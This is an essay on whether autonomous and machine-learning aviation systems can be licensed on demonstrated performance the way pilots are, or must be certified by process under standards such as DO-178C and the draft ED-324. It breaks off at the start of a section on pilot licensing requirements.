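# Licensing autonomous systems on demonstrated performance, compared with certifying them by process

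## Certification, licensing and the meaning of "adaptive" and "non-deterministic"

Public authorities use certification and licensing to decide whether something dangerous may go into use. Certification is the authority's finding, before anyone uses a product, that the product and usually the process that made it meet set requirements. A licence permits a particular person or system to do stated tasks under stated conditions, and the authority can later widen, limit or withdraw it. Aircraft and their software are certified, while pilots and drivers are licensed. The two approaches also tend to rely on different evidence. Regulators approve aircraft software largely on process evidence, which shows how engineers specified, developed, reviewed and checked it. They approve pilots largely on performance evidence, which shows what a candidate can do in front of an examiner.

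Software that learns fits this division badly. Engineers now build systems that make decisions pilots and drivers used to make, often by training them on data instead of writing out the rules. This has led to a proposal to approve such systems the way authorities approve people, by examining what the system does and then letting it work within an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, places and conditions that the approval covers. Whether that is a good idea depends on what each kind of approval attests and on what makes these systems hard to certify. The usual words for that difficulty, "adaptive" and "non-deterministic", often mislead because people apply them to the wrong systems.

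### One flight, two approvals

Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section, a civil aircraft operated in air commerce must have an airworthiness certificate in effect, and its pilot must have an airman certificate for that role. An airline also needs a certificate of its own. US law calls all of these documents certificates, but people ordinarily call the pilot's a licence. The ordinary usage is the better guide, because the aircraft's certificate and the pilot's attest very different things.

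The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves an aircraft in stages, beginning with the design. Under the U.S. Code, it issues a type certificate when it finds that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured", performs properly, and meets the applicable standards. The applicant submits design data and certifies that the data demonstrate compliance, or that other factors make up for any shortfall. The FAA can also require any tests it considers necessary for safety, so the process can include performance evidence. Review can take many years. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) announced an amended type certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX-7 after almost a decade of review, which covered flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting.

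Once the design has its type certificate, a production certificate lets the manufacturer build duplicates. An airworthiness certificate then confirms that an individual aircraft conforms to its type and is in condition for safe operation. The difficult judgement is therefore made once, on the design, and most of the later work is checking that what is built matches it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Airman certificates* (2023) section, the FAA issues a pilot's certificate to an individual it finds qualified for the position and physically able to perform the duties. No design file is involved. The certificate carries that person's name, address and description, and nobody else can use it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airworthiness certificate passes to the new owner with the aircraft. A standard airworthiness certificate stays in force while the aircraft remains on the US register and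 its maintenance follows the rules.

Type certificates and pilot certificates both carry limits. A type certificate can include figures for the aircraft's performance and any terms that safety requires. A pilot certificate states the capacity and class in which the holder may serve. Its terms can also cover how long it lasts, periodic examinations and tests of physical fitness, so the pilot may have to show competence again. The nearest equivalent for an aircraft is maintenance, which keeps it true to its design but does not reassess whether the design is good.

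Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can reinspect an aircraft or re-examine a pilot at any time, and then amend, suspend or revoke the certificate if safety and the public interest require it. Before re-examining a pilot, it must give the pilot a detailed and reasonable basis for doing so. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, normally suspends the FAA's order until the Board rules. The FAA can avoid that delay by declaring an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review the declaration, and the Board has five days to decide.

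Pilot licences and type designs come under review for different reasons. In a 2024 amendment, Congress preserved the FAA's power to re-examine a pilot over an act or omission committed while using the certificate. A bad landing calls only that pilot's licence into question, whereas a fault in a type design affects every copy built to it. Software is closer to a type design in this respect, because every copy of a program has the same mistakes.

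Software that takes over the pilot's decisions cannot hold an airman certificate, which goes to an individual physically fit for the work, so by default it counts as equipment. Congress has already legislated for roughly this kind of equipment. For large transport aircraft, the U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to disclose any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical flight function or changes the flight path or airspeed. The manufacturer must provide the system's design details, intended functions and failure modes, along with a safety assessment. The flight manual must describe how the system works and what the crew should do when it fails.

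Those provisions rely on a crew being present. Without a licensed pilot in the cockpit, the aircraft's papers still show that the equipment performs its intended function, but no document certifies the judgement that an examiner would have looked for in the pilot. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* warns against describing AI as if it were a person, and states that responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over tasks. That shift leaves open what evidence would show that the software is good enough at the pilot's job.

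### Rules about outcomes, evidence about performance

The phrase "performance-based" causes much confusion because it can describe either a rule or the evidence that someone has met it. A rule may require an outcome, such as a car stopping within a certain distance, or a method, such as using two independent hydraulic brake circuits. The manufacturer may offer evidence of performance, such as test-track measurements, or of process, such as design reviews and inspection records. Either kind of evidence can be used to show that a car meets an outcome rule.

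The FAA calls its rules for aircraft systems and equipment performance-based because they require any system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and leave the means largely open. A bill from the Office of Rep. Nehls (2026) uses the phrase in the same way. It would have the FAA consider "performance-based standards" when writing requirements for type certification. In both cases, the phrase describes the rules and does not mean that a manufacturer proves compliance by operating the system and counting its errors.

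Although the top-level rule concerns outcomes, manufacturers mostly show that software complies through evidence of how it was developed. A safety assessment first establishes how severe a failure of the function would be. The function is then given one of five design assurance levels, which correspond to five classes of hazard, from catastrophic to no safety effect. The level determines how much rigour the developers must show, usually under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Its objectives mainly concern how developers plan, specify, write and check the code.

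This arrangement assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study that Honeywell and NASA's Langley Research Center carried out for the FAA, describes safety assurance as depending on this assumption. Where the assumption holds, good records of specification and checking are strong evidence of how the system will behave, and testing mainly confirms what the analysis already shows.

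Licensing machines on demonstrated performance may not require new rules, because an authority could, in principle, keep a rule that specifies an outcome and accept a different kind of evidence that a machine meets it. The FAA expects its existing equipment rules to be adequate for systems that engineers train and then freeze, but it finds the existing guidance on how to show compliance for software and complex hardware inadequate.

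Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that certification of an adaptive system could rest mainly on testing, because "the test difficulty is insuperable unless guided by analysis", and they recommend more formal analysis and less reliance on tests. People are not licensed purely on performance either. US law also requires pilots to have aeronautical experience, and a pilot's logbook is the human counterpart of a development record because it is evidence of how the pilot became competent.

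### Adaptive, learned and learning

Wilkinson and colleagues define an adaptive system as one that uses active feedback to change its behaviour, in pursuit of a goal, when the system or its environment changes. The environment here includes the weather, the physical structure of the aircraft and the computing platform that runs the program. The requirement for active feedback distinguishes adaptive systems from non-adaptive ones.

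The study divides a feedback process into four steps: collect, analyse, decide and act. A conventional controller also follows these steps, so feedback alone does not make a system adaptive. When deciding, a conventional controller selects a response that engineers worked out beforehand for the conditions it detects, whereas an adaptive one alters its own parameters, measures the effect on its performance, and alters them again. The study describes this as carrying out design iterations on the spot. This poses a problem for regulators because some of the design work now happens after approval.

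A system's output can be written as *y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the input and *θ* is the set of adjustable parameters, such as the gains of a controller or the weights of a neural network. In conventional software, engineers choose *θ* by calculation, and it either stays fixed or varies according to a schedule they wrote. In a system that adapts during use, an update rule continues to change *θ*: new *θ* = *g*(old *θ*, *x*, *y*), where *g* adjusts the parameters to improve performance against the goal.

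The same update rule can also run during development and then stop, and Wilkinson and colleagues still count this as an adaptive approach. They distinguish designs that engineers fix at the end of development from "partially adaptive" systems, which change periodically in operation, and "fully adaptive" ones, which change continuously. This broad usage is inconvenient because it groups a network whose weights stay fixed after development with a controller that changes its gains every second.

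The FAA's 2024 roadmap draws a clearer distinction, between learned and learning systems. A learned system is trained offline and does not change in operation, so the version that goes through safety assurance is the one used. A learning system contains the learning mechanism and keeps changing in operation. Nobody can qualify each version in advance, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. The FAA avoids the common labels "offline" and "online" learning because a reader could take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

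Aviation already has learned systems. The roadmap's example is ACAS X, the newer standard for aircraft collision-warning equipment. It replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models produced by machine learning.

The two vocabularies mostly match if "adaptive" describes only systems that adapt in use. An adaptive system is then a learning system by the FAA's test, at least if it counts as AI. A network that is trained and then frozen is learned but not adaptive.

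### Why "deterministic" does not sort these systems

In their glossary, Wilkinson and colleagues define a deterministic system as one in which no randomness enters the development of future states. Given the same starting state and input, it always produces the same output. In a non-deterministic system, the present state and input do not uniquely determine the next state, so two runs with the same starting state and input can diverge.

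"State" has to include everything the system has stored, and people often overlook that for a learning system this includes its parameters, *θ*. A learning system that answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday may still be deterministic, because its parameters have changed in between. If it is, restoring Monday's parameters and replaying the week's inputs in order will reproduce Friday's answer. But the user can't predict that answer without the history. The paper includes this point in its list of the weaknesses of adaptation. A conventional system's performance is predictable, to some degree, from its configuration and conditions, while an adaptive system's performance is predictable only to someone who knows what it has learned so far.

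The researchers defined "deterministic" and then stopped using the term. The project had begun by assuming a contrast between adaptive and deterministic systems. One of its objectives was to compare the two, and another referred to an "adaptive, nondeterministic system approach". The definitions undid that plan in two ways.

No physical system is strictly deterministic, because all have some noise in their electronics or sensors. In practice, engineers call a system deterministic when this noise causes no appreciable variation in its observable behaviour. The definition does not specify how much variation is appreciable, so engineers must judge how much matters for the system's purpose.

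The term "non-deterministic" also doesn't distinguish adaptive systems from other systems. An adaptive system's output may be deterministic or not, depending on where and how it uses feedback, and plenty of non-adaptive software is non-deterministic. The authors therefore argue that the real concern for assurance is whether anyone understands the effect of the adaptation well enough and can predict and verify it.

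The word "deterministic" appears again in the FAA's 2024 roadmap, which describes learned systems as "fixed and deterministic algorithms" but elsewhere calls for formal methods and testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI". On a charitable reading, this means that training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, while the finished product need not. Even so, "fixed" and "deterministic" are separate properties. For example, a frozen language model is fixed, but it is not deterministic if it draws each word at random from a list of likely ones.

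### Five test cases

| System | What sets the parameters | Does it adapt in use? | Is it deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter table, looked up by airspeed | Engineers, before service | No | Yes |
| Multithreaded program | Engineers, before service | No | Not strictly |
| Self-tuning flight controller | The controller, in flight | Yes; it is a learning system | It can be |
| Fleet with offline retraining and frequent updates | Training, between versions | No within a version, yes across versions | Each version can be |
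| Frozen neural network | Training, before service | No; it is a learned system | It can be |

The airspeed lookup table comes from Wilkinson and colleagues. An onboard process reads the airspeed and outside temperature, finds the matching row and uses its parameters. The aircraft's behaviour can change a great deal with conditions, but the table is not adaptive, because engineers filled in every row before the first flight and nothing in the process measures how well the parameters are working. If a wing is damaged and the old parameters no longer suit the aircraft, the process keeps using them. A reviewer can read every row. If engineers had filled the rows by training instead of calculation, the table would be a learned system but still not an adaptive one.

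A multithreaded program runs several strands of computation at once over shared memory. The order in which they read and write that memory can vary from run to run, so identical inputs can lead to different internal states and occasionally to different outputs. Such ordinary software is non-deterministic in the strict sense, even though it doesn't learn or use goal-seeking feedback. Engineers manage this variation through design. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the exact moment of a given calculation may shift dramatically from one time frame to the next, but that what matters is likely to be whether the whole computation finishes before the deadline. If the designers have dealt properly with the concurrency, they can treat the program as deterministic, so non-determinism alone doesn't prevent assurance.

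The self-tuning controller is adaptive in the full sense. In one common arrangement, it has a reference model that describes how the aircraft should respond to a command. It compares the actual response with the model's and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference. The designer of a conventional controller has to choose conservative settings that are safe across a range of conditions but ideal in none of them. A self-tuning controller can be both robust and well suited to current conditions, including ones nobody foresaw.

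Wilkinson and colleagues raise several concerns about this adjustment. It may not settle on a good solution quickly enough to be safe, and stability may decrease while the controller is still adapting to a change. The controller may also adapt to noise in the signal instead of the aircraft's true motion. All of these problems can occur without randomness in the controller.

Such a controller is also hard to reconcile with the idea of conformity to type. If two aircraft leave the factory identical, but one flies for a month in heavy icing and the other in calm desert air, the same stick movement may then produce different responses if their controllers retain what they have learned. That difference matters most to a pilot, and it can arise even when both controllers are deterministic and doing exactly what their designers intended.

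In 2016, adaptive systems had reported uses in industrial plants and missile guidance but none in civil aviation. In 2024 the FAA still treated learning systems as a research topic and expected them to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought agreed assurance methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It also suggested that learning systems may need new regulations for active monitoring or for "recurrent certification", which is similar to the periodic examination of pilots.

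A fleet whose software is periodically retrained is hard to classify as learned or adaptive. The company records data from its aircraft or cars in service, retrains the software, and sends out a new version. Each vehicle runs a fixed program between updates, so it counts as a learned system, and the FAA requires each new version to go through safety assurance. Over a year, however, the fleet and the company's engineers and computers together collect data, analyse it, decide on new parameters and act on them, which is the adaptive loop.

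A fleet counts as learned, rather than learning, because someone checks each new version of the program before it reaches the road or the air. The FAA concedes that the need for assurance limits how often a company can update, and it wants future methods to scale the checking to the revision. Frequent updates let a company correct a fault soon after it shows up in service data, so slow approval can leave a known defect in use. But if the check shrinks to an automatic overnight test, there is little difference between a learned fleet and a learning one.

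A frozen neural network looks like the easiest kind of trained system to certify. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. If the hardware does the arithmetic in a consistent order and the program draws no random numbers, the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can replay any failure exactly, and the network that flies is identical to the one they tested. Non-determinism therefore can't be what makes such a network hard to certify.

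In conventional engineering, as the FAA describes it, designers start from requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and component from them, and justify each lower level by tracing it to the one above. A trained neural network cannot be justified this way. Its lowest-level "requirement" is the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic, and no one can trace an individual weight back to anything the aircraft is supposed to do. Failure analysis is also difficult, because it may be impossible to identify the network's anomalous behaviour in advance.

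Wilkinson and colleagues trace the difficulty to the same feature that makes the technique so convenient: engineers can train a network to reproduce a complicated physical relationship without working out the physics. The network's structure bears little or no resemblance to the process it models, and the intended behaviour exists only in the training data. If the data leave something out, there is no written specification to reveal the omission.

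Repeatability does little to show how a component will behave on untested inputs. A component with ten inputs of 1,024 possible values each has about 10³⁰ input combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about forty million billion years. Conventional software has the same problem, but an engineer can often read the code and argue that every input between two tested values follows the same path and is treated the same way. That argument is usually unavailable for a neural network, so a passed test is firm evidence about the tested input but much weaker evidence about nearby ones.

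A deterministic system can also be consistently wrong. The FAA gives the example of a monitor for pilots' health that works better for some ethnic groups than for others because of biases in its training data. Running the same test twice would not expose this fault. Testers would have to think of including pilots from the groups for which the monitor works less well.

For this kind of gap, the FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by additional tests of the system and the whole aircraft. This performance evidence has to provide assurance that would come from traceability in conventional software.

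## Why process-based certification fits learning systems poorly

Regulators judge nearly all civil airborne software against DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011 to replace DO-178B, the 1992 edition. Compliance is officially voluntary, but developers treat the guidelines as requirements because the FAA allows alternative means of compliance without defining them (Jacklin, 2008, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*). Much of the research on adaptive systems refers to DO-178B, but both editions have the features that cause trouble.

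### How DO-178C works

DO-178C sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. The number of objectives depends on the software's design assurance level, which reflects how severe the effects of a failure could be: 71 for Level A (catastrophic), 69 for Level B (hazardous), 62 for Level C (major), 26 for Level D (minor) and none for Level E (no effect on safety). Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires someone other than the author to do the checking for 30 objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

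Many of the objectives concern tracing. Suppose an aircraft must never deploy its thrust reversers in flight. The software team turns that into a high-level requirement that the program shall block the deploy command unless the aircraft is on the ground. It then writes low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, such as how long the wheel sensors must register weight before the program treats the aircraft as landed, and then writes the code and tests. Records link each step to the one above and the one below. Following the links down shows whether the team has dropped a requirement, and following them up reveals code that no requirement calls for, which the team must remove.

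Some low-level choices, like the exact delay on the wheel sensors, don't come from any higher-level requirement. These "derived requirements" go back to the safety engineers, because they may introduce behaviour that the safety analysis didn't consider.

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests reach, which is called structural coverage. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the reversers deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, two tests can cover both outcomes. Level A requires three: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.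 Code the tests don't reach indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there.

Approval then applies only to one exact version. Under ARP4754A, the companion guidelines for whole aircraft systems, anyone who proposes a change must first analyse how it affects the original safety assessment, and confirm or correct that analysis after verifying the change.

All this work shows that the software matches its specification. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, notes that safety analysis covers only the upper levels of software development, and that below them the goal is correctness with respect to the specification. This approach makes sense as long as a specification exists.

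### The premises, and what breaks them

DO-178C rests on several assumptions that roughly hold for hand-written code. A system can violate them because its parameters come from training, because it keeps learning in service, or because its behaviour is partly random. These causes undermine the assumptions to very different degrees.

Current certification assumes that engineers can state a system's correct behaviour before anyone uses it, according to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA by Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015). They see serious barriers to adaptive control and AI in aircraft. This assumption is harder to meet for trained systems, because engineers often use training for tasks they cannot write down. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe that the intended behaviour emerges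 from training instead of from written "shall" statements. A team can still set a top-level requirement for how often a system must detect a runway, but it cannot break that down into requirements detailed enough to code from.

Systems that keep learning in service pose a further problem, because process-based certification assumes that the requirements are complete. Rushby notes that the requirements for a fully adaptive system are deliberately incomplete, because the system will acquire some of its behaviour in flight. Jacklin adds that conventional controllers have well-known performance measures, such as how much extra amplification or delay they tolerate before becoming unstable, while the requirements for adaptive ones are often only notional. Randomness in a system's behaviour poses little difficulty here, because a requirement can specify a tolerance or an acceptable error rate.

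NATO's *STANAG 4671* is an airworthiness code for fixed-wing military drones of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. It excludes "non-deterministic flight", meaning flight along a profile that nobody has determined in advance, or in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. Because this definition depends on prediction rather than chance, it could cover a strictly deterministic learning system. The same list excludes noise, supersonic flight and the licensing of the drone's crew, and national authorities are expected to approve these matters by other means. The exclusion is therefore not a finding that non-deterministic flight is unsafe. DASA's *Section 4 Chapter 2*, guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, repeats the exclusion.

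The tracing objectives are based on the assumption that the behaviour is in the code. The program that runs a neural network is short and repetitive, and an engineer can trace each line to a requirement such as "compute the output of the second layer". But the behaviour comes from the weights, which nobody can trace to requirements. A team could therefore trace every line of code and still give a reviewer almost no information about what the network does.

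When a system learns in service, its learning rule can be traced to requirements as well as any other code, because engineers write it by hand, but the parameter values that the rule produces after a month of flying cannot. Two views of traceability that seem to conflict are therefore compatible. Jacklin reviews 25 topics in DO-178B and marks six as harder for adaptive systems, including requirements, test cases and the verification plan, but not traceability. Wilkinson and colleagues do count traceability as a difficulty, because a trace should demonstrate that the software has no unintended functions.

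Structural coverage is useful because different behaviours in hand-written code mostly sit on different branches. In a neural network, every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. That test could be one photograph of an empty sky. If the system keeps learning in service, tests that reach all of its code may still not try every state it could learn. Nondeterminism makes coverage less informative even in ordinary software, because a multithreaded program can execute the same lines in a different order on each run, and a coverage tool records only that the lines ran.

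A test also needs a known right answer. For a frozen network, labelled examples supply one, such as pictures in which a person has marked the runway. The labels then serve as part of the specification, so a wrong label makes the test wrong. Where chance affects the result, one run is not enough, and testers must repeat the test and compare the frequency of an outcome with a limit. For a system that learns in service, the right answer may depend on what the system has learned since its last test.

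Finally, the item in use must be the item that the authority approved. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) describes traditional certification as requiring the software and all its supporting evidence in final form. A frozen network can meet this condition, although Bezzecchi and colleagues note that moving it from the powerful ground computers used for training to the aircraft's limited hardware can introduce small discrepancies. A program that draws random numbers can also meet it, because the program itself stays the same. Learning in service violates the condition by changing the item after approval. If every parameter update counted as a change to the product, a controller that updates its gains fifty times a second would need 180,000 impact analyses an hour.

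Making these systems deterministic would therefore solve little. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides by Rushby, lists as one obstacle that an adaptive controller is not "a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm". The lack of a fixed algorithm matters more than the lack of determinism.

### A flight controller that retunes itself

Aviation has some reason to be cautious about adaptive control. In his slides, Rushby attributes the crash of an X-15 research aircraft, which killed its pilot, to adaptive control. He also warns that in adaptive designs generally, the ordinary controller and the adaptation mechanism share one task and can interfere with each other.

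In its part of the 2016 study for the FAA, Honeywell examined a self-tuning controller with a reference model against the objectives of DO-178C. The controller's gains and other adjustable parameters are real numbers, so they have infinitely many possible values even within a narrow permitted range. A digital computer can store only finitely many of these, but a standard 32-bit number still has about 17 million values between 0.5 and 2, and five such parameters have about 10³⁶ combinations. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that no review, test or conventional analysis can feasibly show that the controller meets all its requirements at every setting.

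A single setting is also hard to test. Suppose the gain is 1.0 when the aircraft leaves the factory, and the tester writes in the procedure that a certain command should move the elevator by two degrees. After an hour in turbulence the gain has drifted to 1.3, and the same command moves the elevator by 2.6 degrees. The controller may have adapted correctly to the conditions, or to noise in its sensors. The tester cannot tell which, because nobody worked out beforehand what the gain should be after that hour. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the exact state has evolved through learning and is unobservable, so the tester has trouble establishing what output to expect.

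According to a note in the study's appendix, the chosen controller is deterministic once its initial conditions, including the learned values, are fixed. An engineer could therefore load a known state on a test bench and calculate the output. The engineer would still have to decide which of the 10³⁶ states to load, and whether the controller should be in that state.

The learned state also makes other objectives harder to meet. For example, developers have to show that a program never runs out of time or memory, and learning makes the worst case harder to find. Some objectives looked no harder than usual, such as producing the executable code and perhaps following coding standards. The team ran short of resources before it could settle every objective, so its list of difficulties may be incomplete.

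### Proving what tests cannot cover

The study's remedy moves much of the work from the software to the system around it. Engineers first carry out a safety assessment and build a dependability case, which aviation engineers usually call a safety case. They use this to derive safety requirements for the whole system, and only then apply DO-178C to show that the software meets them.

The requirements restrict each learned parameter to a range that engineers can verify, and the system must detect any breach and fall back to a safe mode. The controller should adapt only when appropriate, and should switch adaptation on and off smoothly. It must also ignore noise, for example by using a dead band, which stops the controller learning when its signals are too weak to be informative.

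Formal analysis is central to the plan because one proof can cover infinitely many settings. One technique the study names is a Lyapunov stability proof. In a simple textbook case, the controller has a single adjustable gain. Let *e* be the difference between the aircraft's response and the reference model's, and let *d* be the difference between the present gain and the unknown ideal gain. Define *V* = *e*² + *d*²/*γ*, where *γ* sets the speed of learning. Under the standard update rule, *V* changes at the rate −2*ae*², where *a* is a positive constant from the reference model. This rate is never positive, so *V* cannot grow, and its starting value limits the size of both *e* and *d*. The proof does not depend on the gain's value, so it holds for every possible value.

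The proof assumes linear aircraft dynamics and continuous time, whereas a flight computer works in discrete steps. Wilkinson and colleagues want engineers to state such assumptions, validate them and monitor for violations. The proof also guarantees only that *d* stays within bounds, not that it reaches zero. Jacklin explains that learning converges only if the signals keep varying enough, and that adding a signal for this purpose worsens the controller's steady performance. A larger *γ* speeds up learning, but high values often make the error oscillate, and engineers usually find the right compromise only in high-fidelity simulation.

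Two techniques the plan needs did not exist in 2016. One is a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes. Testers of ordinary software do this routinely. For example, if a program treats every altitude below 10,000 feet alike, a few tests can stand for the whole range. The other is a measure of how completely the tests and proofs have covered the learned states, as structural coverage does for code. Some of the necessary analysis and modelling tools were also missing. Wilkinson and colleagues still thought their approach fitted the existing regulatory framework without major change, which seems optimistic given those gaps.

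Rushby had already made the general argument for the study's first step in 2009. A standard such as DO-178B specifies the evidence a developer must produce but not the argument for why that evidence makes the product safe. The standard relies on long experience instead, which works well in a conservative field. In a fast-moving one, new designs arrive before anyone has enough experience to write a standard for them. A dependability case explicitly sets out the claim, the evidence and the argument for a particular system. For an adaptive controller, the analysis could then concentrate on the hazards the learning component might create, without having to establish that a neural network is "correct".

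Rushby also acknowledges that a long argument can be plausible and still contain a flaw, whereas a prescriptive standard at least helps establish a minimum level of quality. To address this, Rushby proposes having software check the logic. Engineers express parts of the argument as theorems that the system satisfies a certain claim under certain assumptions. The software will not complete the proof until the engineers have supplied every assumption the proof needs, and people can then concentrate on whether the assumptions are true.

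That last judgement can be the hard part. In May 1997, equipment on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, reset because the indicated roll rate, more than 40 degrees a second, was classed as implausible. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while recovering from a major upset. A formal proof that the reset was safe would have required someone to write down the assumption about roll rates, but it would not have revealed that the assumption was false.

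### Rewriting the process for data and training

Jacklin reports that some developers see no gap, because they think existing assurance methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. Jacklin concedes that a developer can write all the required documents, but argues that DO-178B has no measure of whether their contents are adequate. The FAA and an engineering representative have to judge that, and when Jacklin wrote, they had no certified adaptive flight controller to compare with.

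A better defence of process-based certification is that new standards could fill the gap. If a system's behaviour comes from data and training, a standard can govern those, much as DO-178C governs requirements and code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "learning assurance". In the usual V-shaped development process, a team works down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data, the training and the checking of the model. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the resulting W-shaped process as the reference for a research project on methods and tools that could satisfy it.

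Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe what EASA expects from applicants. Developers must set standards for their data, including its completeness, accuracy and labelling, and verify that their data sets meet them. They must document the whole path from raw data to the deployed model, so that an auditor can find out how a particular version was produced. This documentation traces where the weights came from, but not what each of them is for. Developers must also measure the model's performance on independent data and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer does not degrade that performance. Engineers and users both need explanations of the model's outputs that suit their purposes.

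EASA also asks for quantified bounds on generalisation, or how well the model performs on inputs it has not seen. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. If engineers test a frozen model on 10,000 independent examples, they can be 99.9% confident that its true error rate is at most about 1.9 percentage points above the measured one. This holds only if the examples come from the same conditions as the flights. The margin may be acceptable for an advisory tool, but it is far too wide for a function that must almost never fail.

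These methods are meant for learned systems. EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and it will not accept them in components at Level A or B. Its guidance so far covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It leaves more autonomous systems, such as software that replaces a pilot's judgement, until later. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

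The international standard in preparation has similar limits. EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. The draft treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single "machine learning constituent", and sets objectives for its requirements, data, training, verification and transfer to ordinary software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee writing the standard, limits the first issue to non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples, up to Level C, and explicitly rules out online learning. Developers cannot use the standard for functions that a safety assessment assigns to Level A or B.

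Work on the standard, ED-324, has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that closed in April 2025, and were then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late for the rules the agency must write under the EU's AI Act.

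A second issue of the standard is supposed to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EUROCAE plans a paper by the end of June 2027 on what the standard lacks for covering these techniques. But reinforcement learning can be finished before a system enters service, so even the second issue may not cover systems that keep learning in use. A revised process standard may well work for frozen models in less critical functions, but defenders of process-based certification have not yet produced one for systems that keep learning.

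### Judging the finished model

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different concern about the draft standard, which is that it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed model. The FAA has asked applicants to write requirements for the model's measurable characteristics and then give evidence that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how large its errors are likely to be on new data, and how much a small change in the input alters the output. The FAA also wants to know how the model behaves outside its operating envelope and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

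The committee might reply that its draft already does much of this. Its presentation describes the approach as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. That is a considerable concession for a process standard. When nobody can read a model's design, the case for its safety has to rely less on records of how a team built it and more on measurements of the finished product.

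Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through the FAA's version of this approach. The network recommends efficient cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that required much more computation. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a Level D function whose advice the pilot can always ignore. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating envelope, an account of its training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which is a document for settling novel questions in a particular project. The paper set out how this evidence could satisfy the regulations.

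The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a learned system, but it was an easy case, and not only because the stakes were low. The network replaced a conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply the right answer for any test input. A network that recognises runways has no such reference.

For more critical functions, the FAA and NASA are considering an alternative based on three "overarching properties". Intent means the defined behaviour is what the users need. Correctness means the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE companies for the FAA, applied these properties to a hypothetical Level A system. Cameras on the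 nose and wings photograph the runway after touchdown, neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and the autopilot steers.

Paul and colleagues use structured arguments to connect facts about the network, such as its robustness and training data, to hazards of the whole aircraft. They consider the results promising but think the method needs more work before it is robust and practical. Innocuity is probably the hardest property to establish, because nobody can identify the part of a neural network that exceeds its intended function. The arguments apply only to networks trained on labelled examples. The system is a research case, so the study does not show that a regulator would accept a real one.

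*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, another report for the FAA, came out in June 2026, but the project ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and ended before the first ballot on ED-324 closed. The report evaluates current verification methods and newer ones, including run-time assurance and plans for handling failures in flight. It finds that aviation needs significantly better assurance frameworks and certification processes before it can safely use AI in critical systems. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and further research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. These changes go further than Wilkinson and colleagues thought necessary in 2016, but they had examined a single adaptive controller, while the newer report covers AI in aviation more broadly,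 from collision avoidance to autonomous flight control.

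## The human pilot's licence as a model for machines

Aviation authorities license human pilots without being able to inspect or specify how they think, which makes the pilot's licence an obvious precedent for judging neural networks by their performance. But the flight with an examiner is only one requirement for a licence, and some of the others have no clear equivalent for a machine.

### What a pilot has to show

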